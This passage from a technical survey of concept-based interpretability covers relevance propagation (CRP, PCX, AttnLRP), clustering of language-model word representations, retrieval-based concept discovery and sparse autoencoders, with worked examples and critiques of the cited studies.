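### Typical and unusual decisions

CRP explains one prediction at a time, and an analyst cannot read thousands of such explanations. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore summarise them with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX). For every training image of a class, the program records a vector $\nu$ with the relevance of each channel. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the vectors as a set of overlapping clouds:

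$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathcal{N}(\nu; \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

Each cloud has a centre $\mu_i$, a shape $\Sigma_i$ and a share $\lambda_i$ of the images. The centre is a prototype of one typical way of reaching the prediction, and the program illustrates it with the nearest training image. A new prediction with a low $p(\nu)$ is unusual for its class. The difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which channels the prediction relied on more or less than the prototype. In one photograph of a flamingo, for instance, a water channel had more relevance than usual and a channel for the colour red had less.

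The prototypes revealed several problems with ImageNet. Those for "tiger cat" included actual tigers, the same labelling error that Huang and colleagues noticed with ACE's clusters. For "carton", the most characteristic channel responded to a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image. Another cluster consisted of unusual carton images that contained cats, and the network used features of the cats as evidence for "carton".

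PCX would not flag a prediction based on the watermark, because so many training images have the watermark that the prediction would look typical. PCX measures how far a decision departs from the network's usual decisions, so a person has to inspect the prototypes to find out whether those usual decisions are sound. Dreyer and colleagues draw the same lesson from the carton class. They also describe a network that mistook a blurry scene for a "Windsor tie". The prediction looked typical because many training photographs of ties were blurry, and the network had learned to associate blur with the class.

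On networks trained to recognise birds, PCX averaged 98.0 at detecting images from unrelated datasets, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is guessing. The best of three established methods averaged 92.0. On networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, one of those methods was slightly better than PCX on average.

PCX needs many examples to estimate the shape of each cloud. A full matrix $\Sigma_i$ for 512 channels has more than 131,000 distinct entries, over a hundred times the number of training photographs in any ImageNet class. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with little data.

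### Cars in a flood

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) applied PCX to drone images of a flood. One network outlined flooded areas and another, YOLOv6s6, detected cars. For the flooded areas, the ten prototypes included long, narrow floods, wide inundated plains and flooded streets.

The car detector had four prototypes: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. They came from the network's first convolutional block, where channels respond to tiny patches of the image. This may be why colour separates them so clearly. The blurry group made up 11 per cent of the training examples. Its relevance vector pointed in almost the opposite direction to the average for all cars, with a cosine similarity of $-0.98$.

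Heydari and colleagues suggest warning users when a new detection falls into this group. That seems sensible, but the prototype may partly just identify detections in which the network already had low confidence. LRP divides up the detection score, so if the score is negative before the network converts it to a probability, the relevance will tend to be negative too.

In one example, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. A channel that the researchers describe as "white vehicle side windows" had far more relevance than in the nearest prototype, and PCX flagged the detection as an outlier. An emergency worker could use such a warning, and the over-used channel gives a plausible reason for the mistake. But this is a single case, and the study does not report how many false detections PCX flags or how often it flags detections of real cars.

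### Channels with several meanings

CRP's maps are easiest to read when each channel represents one thing. Channel 350 represents both cars and reptile skin, and masking the other channels cannot separate the two. Choosing examples for one class at a time helps, because the alligator examples will not include limousines, but this fails when both meanings matter in the same image.

Some channels have no clear interpretation. For a photograph of a koala, Achtibat and colleagues found four relevant channels whose maps fell on the animal's face, but they could not tell what the channels detected there. They had similar difficulty interpreting channels for a lampshade and a grey catbird. They list possible causes, including redundant channels, abstract patterns that have no human equivalent, and a poor choice of example images. Researchers disagree about how common channels with several meanings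 are, but the mathematics does not require single channels, so the same backward pass can start from a factor or a sparse feature.

A network also has too many channels for a person to inspect individually. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, address this with the help of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. For each channel or neuron $k$, SemanticLens collects a set $\mathcal{E}_k$ of images that activate it strongly and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant part. It then averages their CLIP vectors $\mathcal{F}(x)$:

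$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{E}_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

About 30 images per neuron are enough for the average to stabilize. An analyst can type "watermark" and retrieve the neurons whose vectors are closest to that text, or find neurons that match none of the concepts she expected. She can also compare two networks by looking up each neuron's nearest counterpart in the other. CRP relevance scores show which of the retrieved neurons contributed to a given prediction.

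The average can misrepresent a neuron that has several meanings, since a vector halfway between cars and vegetables may be close to neither. SemanticLens also selects its images by activation, so it would probably describe filter 361 as detecting thin white lines and miss the filter's role in reading watermarks. Because CLIP supplies the descriptions, a pattern that CLIP represents poorly will be hard to find by searching.

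### The choice of propagation rule

Conservation does not determine how to divide relevance. Suppose a unit has relevance 2 and receives contributions of 3 and $-1$ from two units below. The basic rule gives them 3 and $-1$. The $z^+$-rule, which passes relevance only along positive contributions, gives them 2 and 0. Both pairs add up to 2, but only the basic rule shows the second unit as evidence against the class. The $\gamma$-rule lies in between because it gives positive contributions extra weight but still counts negative ones.

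The button filters therefore depend on the rule as well as the network. If researchers start from a positive score and apply the $z^+$-rule in every layer of a ReLU network, no channel can have negative relevance, so filter 357 could not count against "remote control".

Dreyer and colleagues measured how the rule affects PCX. To measure faithfulness, they removed the channels that mattered most to a prototype and recorded the fall in the class score. To measure stability, they compared prototypes from different subsets of the data. To measure coverage, they tested how often the prototypes assigned new images to the correct one of eight similar animal classes, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Each table cell lists scores for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 in that order, and higher is better.

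| Method | Faithfulness | Stability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, $\varepsilon$-rule | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 |
| LRP, different rules by layer | 12.6 / 13.6 / 7.5 | 98.1 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 42.3 / 56.5 / 50.2 |
| Activation times gradient | 12.2 / 14.2 / 6.7 | 91.8 / 90.7 / 84.1 | 56.2 / 66.3 / 50.8 |
| Mean activation | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 |

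All the relevance methods have much better coverage than activations, which supports the idea that relevance filters out patterns the network does not use for the class. The gains in faithfulness are smaller. Among the LRP variants, the $\varepsilon$-rule has the best coverage, while mixing rules gives more stable prototypes.

The first and third rows are almost identical for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and this is no coincidence. In a network with ReLUs, the basic rule gives each unit its activation times the derivative of the class score:

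$$R_i = a_i \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_i}$$

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this simple attribution rule. On ReLU networks, LRP differs from it only when researchers choose other rules. The two methods also differ on EfficientNet, which uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

The best rule can also depend on the test. Heydari and colleagues found that the $\varepsilon$-rule performed best among the LRP rules when they deleted or inserted channels, but they note that the $z^+$-rule does better in tests that compare heat maps with an object's known location. So a rule that produces tidy heat maps is not necessarily the best one for ranking channels.

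### Relevance in transformers

Transformers need additional rules because they contain operations that a simple weighted sum cannot describe. In an attention layer, each token receives a mixture of vectors from other tokens. A softmax function turns raw scores into the mixing weights, and the layer multiplies these weights by the vectors. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, provide rules for each operation:

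- For the softmax, they approximate the function by a straight line at the current input. If $s_i$ is the $i$-th output and $R'_i$ its relevance, the input $x_i$ receives $x_i (R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j)$. A bias term absorbs the rest, so the inputs do not receive all the relevance.
- For a product of a mixing weight and a vector entry, each receives half the relevance.
- For normalization layers, which rescale a vector to a standard size, relevance passes through unchanged. The straight-line method would fail here, because doubling the whole input hardly changes the output, so almost no relevance would get through.

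Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product is a convention with a mathematical justification, but it isn't the only option. The flood network also multiplies a signal by a gate, and Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal. Both rules conserve relevance, but under theirs, a channel that acts only by opening or closing a gate would appear to have contributed nothing.

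Achtibat and colleagues evaluated their rules by removing parts of the input in order of relevance. The score is the gap between the effects of removing the most relevant parts first and removing the least relevant first, and a larger gap is better. On a vision transformer, an earlier version of LRP scored 2.53 with the $\varepsilon$-rule and 6.06 with the $\gamma$-rule. AttnLRP, which also used the $\gamma$-rule, scored 6.19, so nearly all the improvement on this model came from changing the rule for ordinary linear layers. The attention rules mattered more in the language model LLaMa 2-7b, where they raised the score for predicting words in Wikipedia from 7.85 to 10.93 without the $\gamma$-rule.

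Differences also arise from which parts of the architecture a method covers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers did not redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing methods also ignore the positional encoding, which represents word order, and that this violates conservation.

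Even a complete set of rules would not make relevance equal to the effect of removing something. If the score in the dog example were $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{fur} + \text{eye} - 5)$, it would be 5. The basic rule would give fur a relevance of 6 and the bias $-5$, but removing fur would lower the score by only 5, because the ReLU keeps the score from going below zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this kind of disagreement in larger models.

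Relevance can still help researchers find promising places to intervene. Achtibat and colleagues gave the language model Phi-1.5 the start of a sentence about where the ice bear lives, and the model completed it with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that was active on sentences about cold temperatures. When the researchers turned this neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the sugary treats of the candy store. This shows that the sweets neuron can steer the text towards sweets. But because the researchers changed both neurons at once, the result does not show how much the original answer depended on the cold neuron.

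## Clustering word representations in language models

In a language model, a word in its sentence takes the place of an image segment. Clustering the activations of many words produces groups such as ice hockey teams or adjectives ending in "-est", and each group is treated as a concept. Each row of $A$ is one occurrence of a word, so the same word can appear in many rows and in several clusters.

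### Why one word has many vectors

A transformer starts every occurrence of a token with the same vector, but attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the vectors for different occurrences diverge in later layers. "Trump" can be a surname, part of a building's name, a verb or a playing card. In a late layer, the vector for the verb may be closer to "outweigh" than to the surname. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) calls such uses the facets of a word.

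Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) developed the standard procedure for clustering word representations in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. BERT is a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides. The researchers ran 250,000 sentences from 2018 news articles through a 12-layer version and recorded one vector per word at every layer. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces.

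Those sentences contain about five million words, far too many for the clustering algorithm, so the researchers dropped grammatical words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This left about 210,000 occurrences. The upper limit removed many common words, presumably including "Trump" in this sample of 2018 news. Common words tend to have the most senses, so the study is a weak test of whether clusters separate the senses of a word.

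### Two merges by Ward's criterion

Agglomerative clustering starts with every occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until $K$ remain. Ward's criterion picks the merge that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the increase is

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|_2^2$$

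Suppose a layer has only two units and gives these activations:

| Word | Context | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | "President Trump said" | $(0,0)$ |
| Obama | "President Obama said" | $(0,2)$ |
| Trump | "outside Trump Tower" | $(3,1)$ |
| trump | "facts trump fears" | $(8,0)$ |
| outweigh | "benefits outweigh costs" | $(9,3)$ |

For two single vectors, the increase is half their squared distance. The two presidents are closest, with a squared distance of 4, so merging them gives an increase of 2. Merging any other pair would give an increase of at least 5. The centre of the merged presidents is $(0,1)$.

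The two cheapest options for the second merge are:

| Merge | Squared distance between centres | Weight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents with "Trump Tower" | 9 | $2/3$ | 6 |
| "trump" with "outweigh" | 10 | $1/2$ | 5 |

Ward's criterion joins the two verbs, although the other two centres are closer together, because it weights the distance between centres by a factor that grows with cluster size. This makes large clusters less likely to absorb their neighbours. A third merge would add "Trump Tower" to the presidents, leaving one cluster of names and one of verbs.

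This is the same squared error that k-means reduces, but k-means can later move a vector to another cluster, whereas agglomerative clustering never undoes a merge. Agglomerative clustering does, however, produce a tree. Two clusters that would merge next are siblings in the tree, and an analyst can check whether they form a sensible broader concept.

Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters per layer, with an average of 210 word occurrences in each. They chose this number by trial and error to avoid clusters of more than 1,000 occurrences and a large number of clusters with fewer than five different words. The silhouette score was not a reliable way to choose it. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022) also used 1,000 clusters and found that its results were not sensitive to the number.

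### What people saw in BERT's clusters

Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 clusters (87 per cent) to be meaningful. They also examined 187 clusters with their siblings, and judged that 142 of these pairs (76 per cent) formed a meaningful larger group. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British ones combined into "rock bands".

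Fleiss' kappa for the two questions was 0.61 and 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator with the final consolidated answers, which that annotator had helped to shape, so two people working independently would probably agree less often.

Some clusters made distinctions that standard linguistic categories do not. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, as in "9.6%", and its sibling contained those used for sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". Others separated land animals from sea animals, or grouped places in Germany. Of the 174 labels the annotators created, 152 described meaning. The rest described spelling, word form or, in one case, position in the sentence.

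### Known categories and how they change by layer

Dalvi and colleagues compared the clusters with established categories, counting a match when at least 90 per cent of a cluster's words had the same tag. The table gives the number of matches among the 1,000 clusters in the last layer, and the layers in which each type of match was most common. A cluster can match several categories.

| Category | Matches in last layer | Most common in |
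|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 | Middle and higher layers |
| Capitalisation | 229 | Higher layers |
| Semantic tag | 96 | Middle and higher layers |
| Detailed grammatical role (CCG) | 87 | Middle and higher layers |
| Type of phrase | 63 | Middle and higher layers |
| WordNet, a dictionary of related meanings | 39 | Embedding and lower layers |
| First word of the sentence | 35 | Last layers |
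| Shared letter sequence | 20 | Embedding layer |
| LIWC, a list of psychological word groups | 15 | Embedding and lower layers |
| Suffix | 5 | Lower-middle layers |

When the researchers reduced the part-of-speech tags to nine broad ones, the share of clusters that matched rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Some of the remaining clusters mixed related categories, such as singular and plural nouns for food and plants. Others had a clear theme that no tag covered, such as compound words, and some made no sense to the researchers. A cluster can also match a category without being identical to it. For example, both clusters of decimal numbers match "cardinal number", even though they differ from each other.

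Dalvi and colleagues conclude that lower layers mainly capture the surface form of words and higher layers capture semantic relations. But WordNet and LIWC categories, which group words by meaning, matched the clusters best in the lower layers, where there were clusters for family relations and directions in space. This may be because the researchers looked words up in WordNet and LIWC without considering the sentence, so an occurrence of a word could keep the same tag even after context had changed what its vector represented. The other semantic tags came from a classifier that took the whole sentence as input, and these matched best in higher layers.

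### Word identity and overlapping properties

The limit of ten occurrences per word ensures that an average cluster of 210 occurrences contains at least 21 different words. But a word's usual meaning can still outweigh its meaning in a particular sentence. One cluster contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence that used the word to praise welfare staff for careful management.

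Dalvi and colleagues treat this as a sign of gender bias, because nothing in the sentence refers to women. They may be partly right, since the cluster groups domestic jobs with female relatives. But BERT's vector for "housekeeping" may also just have stayed close to the word's literal meaning. Comparing many literal and figurative uses of the same words would help separate these explanations.

*To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) uses a baseline that puts all occurrences of a word's dictionary form into one cluster, regardless of context, and measures how well this alone recovers known concepts. A method that hardly beats this baseline gains little from its contextual vectors. Context clearly mattered for the two clusters of decimal numbers, because "9.6" can belong to either.

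Hard clustering also hides overlap between concepts. In an example from Dalvi and colleagues, annotators would give a single cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of sentences separate tags for Germany, football, first names and sentence position. Covering every combination of ten nationalities and five professions would take 50 clusters, while a factorization could in principle use 15 parts, one for each nationality and profession.

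### Explaining a single prediction with LACOAT

Clusters describe a whole collection of text. To explain a single prediction, Yu and colleagues developed latent concept attribution (LACOAT), which finds the words that mattered to the prediction and shows the clusters they belong to:

1. The program clusters the training data's activations with Ward's criterion. It ignores words with fewer than five occurrences and samples 20 occurrences of each remaining word. For text classification, it also includes the marker token that represents each whole text.
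2. It finds the most important tokens in the new text with integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the derivative of the class score along a straight line from a zero vector to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k(tx)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

3. It keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total attribution, and a classifier assigns each of them to a cluster.
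4. ChatGPT receives the input and examples from the cluster, and describes what they have in common.

In one film review, a fine-tuned BERT mistook a negative opinion for a positive one. The cluster that LACOAT returned contained training sentences with mixed opinions, and ChatGPT found no clear relation between them and the review. This could alert a user that the prediction is doubtful, but it does not identify what misled the model.

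Four people evaluated 50 such explanations. By majority vote, the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, while ChatGPT's description, which was meant to make the cluster easier to understand, helped in only 17. The description helped with only one of the 22 incorrect predictions.

The classifier in step 3 is a weak point. On the sentiment task, it assigned only 68 per cent of held-out activations from BERT's last layer to the correct cluster. The correct cluster was among its top five predictions 94 per cent of the time, which suggests that many clusters lie very close together. Showing several likely clusters would convey this uncertainty better than showing one.

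To test whether the clusters affected predictions, Yu and colleagues subtracted the cluster's average vector from the marker token's activation in the last layer of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. This changed 44 per cent of sentiment predictions and 46 per cent of toxicity predictions, but only 9 per cent of predictions on a task that required comparing two sentences. Subtracting random vectors of the same length changed less than 1 per cent of predictions on every task.

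This shows that the subtracted vectors matter, but not that each cluster is a distinct concept the model uses. In RoBERTa's last layer, 95 per cent of the sentiment clusters came almost entirely from texts of one class, positive or negative. Subtracting the average of any positive cluster might therefore remove the general difference between positive and negative. Subtracting the average of another cluster from the same class would be a stricter control than subtracting a random vector.

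Subtraction also removes the same amount however strongly the input contains the concept, so it can push an activation too far. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) replaces it with orthogonal projection. If $v$ is the cluster's average vector, the new activation is

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|_2^2}\,v$$

which removes exactly the component along $v$.

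### Clustering more text

Ward's method in its usual form compares every pair of vectors, so doubling the number of vectors roughly quadruples the memory it needs. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that 200,000 vectors require about 400 gigabytes. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) looked for algorithms that use fewer computing resources and extended the approach to larger language models and to phrases. Yu and colleagues report that k-means was a viable alternative.

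Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared a learned codebook with agglomerative clustering and k-means in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. The codebook method transforms each activation with a small network, replaces the result with the nearest of about 400 codebook vectors, and trains a second network to rebuild the original activation from that vector. Each codebook vector moves towards the average of the transformed activations assigned to it, so the method resembles k-means in a learned space.

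On activations from Qwen2.5-3B, agglomerative clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens. It used 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger samples. K-means handled 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes with 17.5 gigabytes, and the codebook took about nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes. K-means can also process data in small batches, so it does not inherently need as much memory as it used here.

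The methods that need less computation did not clearly produce worse clusters. Three language models ranked the clusters by how well they fitted the studied model's output, and the codebook had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Agglomerative clustering was best in three and k-means in one.

The researchers also projected out the assigned cluster's direction and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed. For RoBERTa on film reviews, all three methods produced changes between 0.48 and 0.50, as would be expected if each mostly removes the same difference between positive and negative texts. The methods differed more on Llama-2-7B. For toxicity, the change was 0.12 with the codebook, 0.08 with agglomerative clustering and 0.05 with k-means.

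### Labelling clusters automatically

Naming a thousand clusters per layer by hand is slow. *ConceptX* (2022) automatically labels clusters that match known linguistic categories and leaves people to examine the rest. This saves work on familiar clusters, but not on the new concepts that unsupervised discovery is meant to find.

Language models can also label these clusters. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) compared labels from people and language models for 500 clusters of programming tokens, and found that the language models' labels were often more consistent and expressive than people's. Such labels can still be wrong. When Yu and colleagues told ChatGPT which class the model had predicted, it wrote an explanation connecting the input, the cluster and the class whether or not the prediction was right, so they withheld the prediction.

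*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) gives a labelling model up to 20 of a cluster's most frequent tokens, four contexts and the ten most frequent next-token predictions, and the model writes a label of two to six words. The study treats these labels as hypotheses and excludes them from the metrics it uses to evaluate discovery, so a persuasive but wrong label cannot raise a cluster's score.

### Clustering the signs of activations

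Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, keep only the sign of each activation. They run each token in a language model's vocabulary through the model, preceded only by a start-of-text marker. For each unit, they record whether the token's activation is above or below the vocabulary average. The distance between two tokens is the number of units on which their signs differ.

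The program takes every token as a seed and finds its 60 nearest neighbours. For "France", these include Paris, Spain and Germany. Nearly all the neighbours have the same sign on some units, but their signs are split on others. The program clusters the neighbours using only the units with split signs, which separates names for the capital from other countries. It discards groups that have fewer than eight members or whose signs are not much more predictable than those of a random group.

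Across four models, the method produced between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts per catalogue. To test a concept, Nalagatla and colleagues split its members in half, found the signs typical of one half, and checked whether the other half matched them better than random tokens did. The average probability that a held-out member scored higher than a random token was between 0.985 and 1.000.

These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the program had already put both halves in the same group based on their similar signs, so the held-out members were not independent evidence. The random tokens were also easy to tell apart from the held-out members. The test shows that the groups are compact, but a compact group need not mean anything to a person. A control with untrained networks is more informative and shows that the groups depend on training. The same procedure found no concepts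 from 200 seeds in two such networks, and only one, an incoherent group, in a third.

The number of concepts depends heavily on the rule for merging duplicate groups. The program merges two groups only if the tokens they share make up at least 90 per cent of all the tokens in the two groups combined. Two groups of 18 that differ by one token each share 17 out of 19, or 89 per cent, so they count as separate concepts. In the largest catalogue, the typical group has 18 members and the vocabulary has about 248,000 tokens, so an average token would belong to roughly 50 concepts. Nalagatla and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold determines the count, and they do not treat the count as a total.

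This overlap lets a word belong to more than one cluster, but the vectors don't reflect context. Each token has only one, so "trump" the verb and "trump" the card start out identical. Nalagatla and colleagues tested whether concepts found this way still worked in sentences, using 175 concepts defined by hand-picked words. For words with two senses, the concept's signs matched better in the sentence with the relevant sense in 69 to 83 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. "Train" matched "vehicle" much better in the appropriate sentence, but "copper" matched "metal" better in the sentence with the other sense.

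### Finding concepts by retrieval

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, skip the clustering and search stored activations only when they have one to explain. Their system, HARP, stores 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B with the text around each one. A language model acts as an agent that can search this database, but it cannot see the text it is trying to explain:

1. The agent retrieves the stored activations most similar to the target and reads the surrounding text.
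2. It proposes a shared theme, such as music, and averages the relevant activations to get a direction $u$ of length one.
3. It removes that direction from the target, $a' = a - (a \cdot u)u$, and searches again.
4. If the theme has disappeared from the results, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

HARP removes one concept at a time, so unlike hard clustering, it can find several in a single activation. If one direction is not enough to remove a theme, the agent can use a subspace of three to five dimensions. The check in the last step is not strict, because the agent is instructed to return the full number of concepts even if some fail it.

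Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They used 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress (BILLS) and 200 short Wikipedia passages (WIKI). Each method received a passage's average activation and named five concepts. Another language model judged the concepts on coverage (how many of the passage's main ideas they included) and importance (how central each concept was to the passage). It judged both twice, first against the passage and then against concepts that people had written.

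HARP scored highest on both measures for both datasets. Its coverage was 1.9 times that of the autoencoder and 1.6 times that of the oracle. The oracle scored lower because about a quarter of its later concepts on BILLS and almost a third on WIKI were near-duplicates of earlier ones.

These results show that HARP is good at identifying what a passage is about from its average activation. They do not show that Gemma uses the concepts, because "importance" here means importance to the passage, not to the network's output. HARP's agent also reads the text around similar activations, while the autoencoder's results depend on short feature labels that are often vague. Part of HARP's advantage may therefore come from having better material for writing descriptions.

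The comparison on BILLS also depended on a change to the database. The original collection, about 3,900 documents of many kinds, contained so little legal text that no nearby activation matched the subject of the bills. The researchers added a small set of legal documents that did not overlap with the test passages, and HARP then performed well. They present this as an advantage over autoencoders and oracles, which would need retraining, but the other methods were not adjusted in this way.

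Clustering also depends on the corpus. BERT's clusters included ice hockey teams and rock bands because the text came from news articles, and medical records would presumably produce different clusters. Yu and colleagues found that clusters became sparse and incoherent with fewer than 1,000 training examples. A missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, unless the corpus contains enough examples of that concept.

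## Sparse autoencoder features compared with clusters and factors

HARP runs a new search for every activation it explains. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions in advance from millions of activations, then describes any new activation as a mixture of a few of them. Researchers call these directions features.

### Encoder, dictionary and sparsity

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The classic version has a narrow middle layer, which forces it to compress the input. If such a network is entirely linear, PCA gives the best solution, as *Position* notes. A sparse autoencoder instead has a wide middle layer in which only a few units can be active at once.

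Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard design. For an activation vector $a$, the encoder computes the coefficients $u$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((a - b_d)W + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{a} = uV + b_d$$

Each row of $V$ is the concept vector of one feature. The vector $b_d$ starts as the average activation, so the features describe departures from the average. Training adjusts $W$, $V$ and the two bias vectors to minimise

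$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_j$$

The second term penalises large coefficients and pushes most coefficients to zero. Training also keeps every row of $V$ at length one. Otherwise it could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

The penalty also makes the coefficients too small. For example, if an activation contains 3 units of a single feature and $\lambda = 1$, minimising $(3-u)^2 + u$ gives a coefficient of $u = 2.5$. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $K$ largest coefficients and setting the rest to zero.

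Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, place sparse autoencoders in the factorization family by adding another constraint to the shared objective:

$$\min_{U,V} \|A - UV\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad U = \Psi(A), \quad \text{at most } K \text{ non-zero entries in each row of } U$$

Here $\Psi$ is the encoder. With $K=1$ the method is close to k-means, except that the coefficient can vary in size. As in semi-NMF, the coefficients are non-negative, here because of the ReLU, while $V$ can have entries of either sign. The method therefore also works on transformer activations. Unlike semi-NMF, it limits the number of active concepts and computes $U$ with a fixed formula instead of solving for it.

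### Three concepts in two dimensions

The main argument for large dictionaries is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space cannot have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some features must have directions that partly overlap.

Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart: wheel at $(1, 0)$, lettering at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and blue light at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The simplest encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

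| Concepts present | Activation | Coefficients from the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | $(1, 0)$ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wheel and lettering | $(0.5, 0.87)$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | $(0, 0)$ | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, the encoder recovers it perfectly. When two are present, it identifies the right ones but halves their amounts, because each direction points partly against the other. When all three are present, the activation is the same as if none were, so no method could recover them. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur at once.

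It works much better in high dimensions. Two random unit vectors in a 768-dimensional space have a dot product of magnitude about 0.04, compared with 0.5 in this example. Such a space can hold many thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, and they interfere little as long as few are active together.

PCA would find at most two directions in the plane, and they would be perpendicular, so at least two of the three concepts would have no direction of their own. A larger dictionary can list all three, but it also makes reconstruction too easy, because non-negative amounts of any three directions spaced like these can produce every point in the plane, whether or not the directions mean anything. The sparsity constraint therefore has to select a good dictionary by favouring the one that can describe each activation with the fewest entries.

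The second row of the table also shows a limitation of using an encoder. A solver that searched for the best sparse coefficients would return 1, 1, 0, which fits exactly. A single-layer encoder cannot match the solver in every case. To give the wheel a coefficient of 1 both alone and alongside either of the others, the encoder would need an output for the wheel that doesn't change along the other two directions. In a plane, such an output would be the same for every activation, so it could not be 0 when the wheel is absent.

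### One dictionary for a whole data set

The main practical differences from the older methods are scale and reuse.

| Method | Data for one dictionary | Concepts | Coefficients for a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 50 photographs of one class | Up to 25 clusters | Nearest cluster centre |
| CRAFT | Images assigned to one class | 25 parts | Non-negative least squares |
| MCD | Photographs of one class | About 5 subspaces | Projection onto the subspaces |
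| Clusters in BERT | News sentences | 1,000 clusters per layer | A separate classifier |
| Sparse autoencoder of Stevens and colleagues | All ImageNet training photographs | 24,576 features | One pass through the encoder |

CRAFT's 25 parts are far fewer than ResNet-50's 2,048 channels, while the autoencoder has 32 features for each of the vision transformer's 768 dimensions. These contrasts are not absolute, since BERT's 1,000 clusters also outnumber its 768 dimensions, and a researcher could run NMF on many classes at once.

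A sparse autoencoder trained on the whole data set can learn one feature for a pattern that several classes share. ACE, by contrast, finds the stripes of zebras and lionfish separately, and ConceptExplainer needed a second round of clustering to link them. Training on the whole data set also makes the dictionary too large for anyone to read in full, so Stevens and colleagues let the analyst select part of an image, add up the coefficients there, and see examples of the strongest features.

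The encoder makes this scale possible. Stevens and colleagues trained on 100 million activations, one for each sampled image patch. A full matrix $U$ with 24,576 columns would have about 2.5 trillion entries and take up almost 10 terabytes. An autoencoder computes each row as needed and never stores the matrix, which avoids the memory limit that semi-NMF runs into on language models.

### Editing a feature to test it

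Stevens and colleagues used the dictionary to change one concept at a time and observe the effect on the prediction. Their procedure encodes the activation, changes the coefficient of one feature from $u_j$ to $u_j'$, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The reconstruction error then cancels, leaving

$$a' = a + (u_j' - u_j)\,v_j$$

so an imperfect reconstruction cannot by itself alter the prediction. The edit only moves the activation along the feature's direction.

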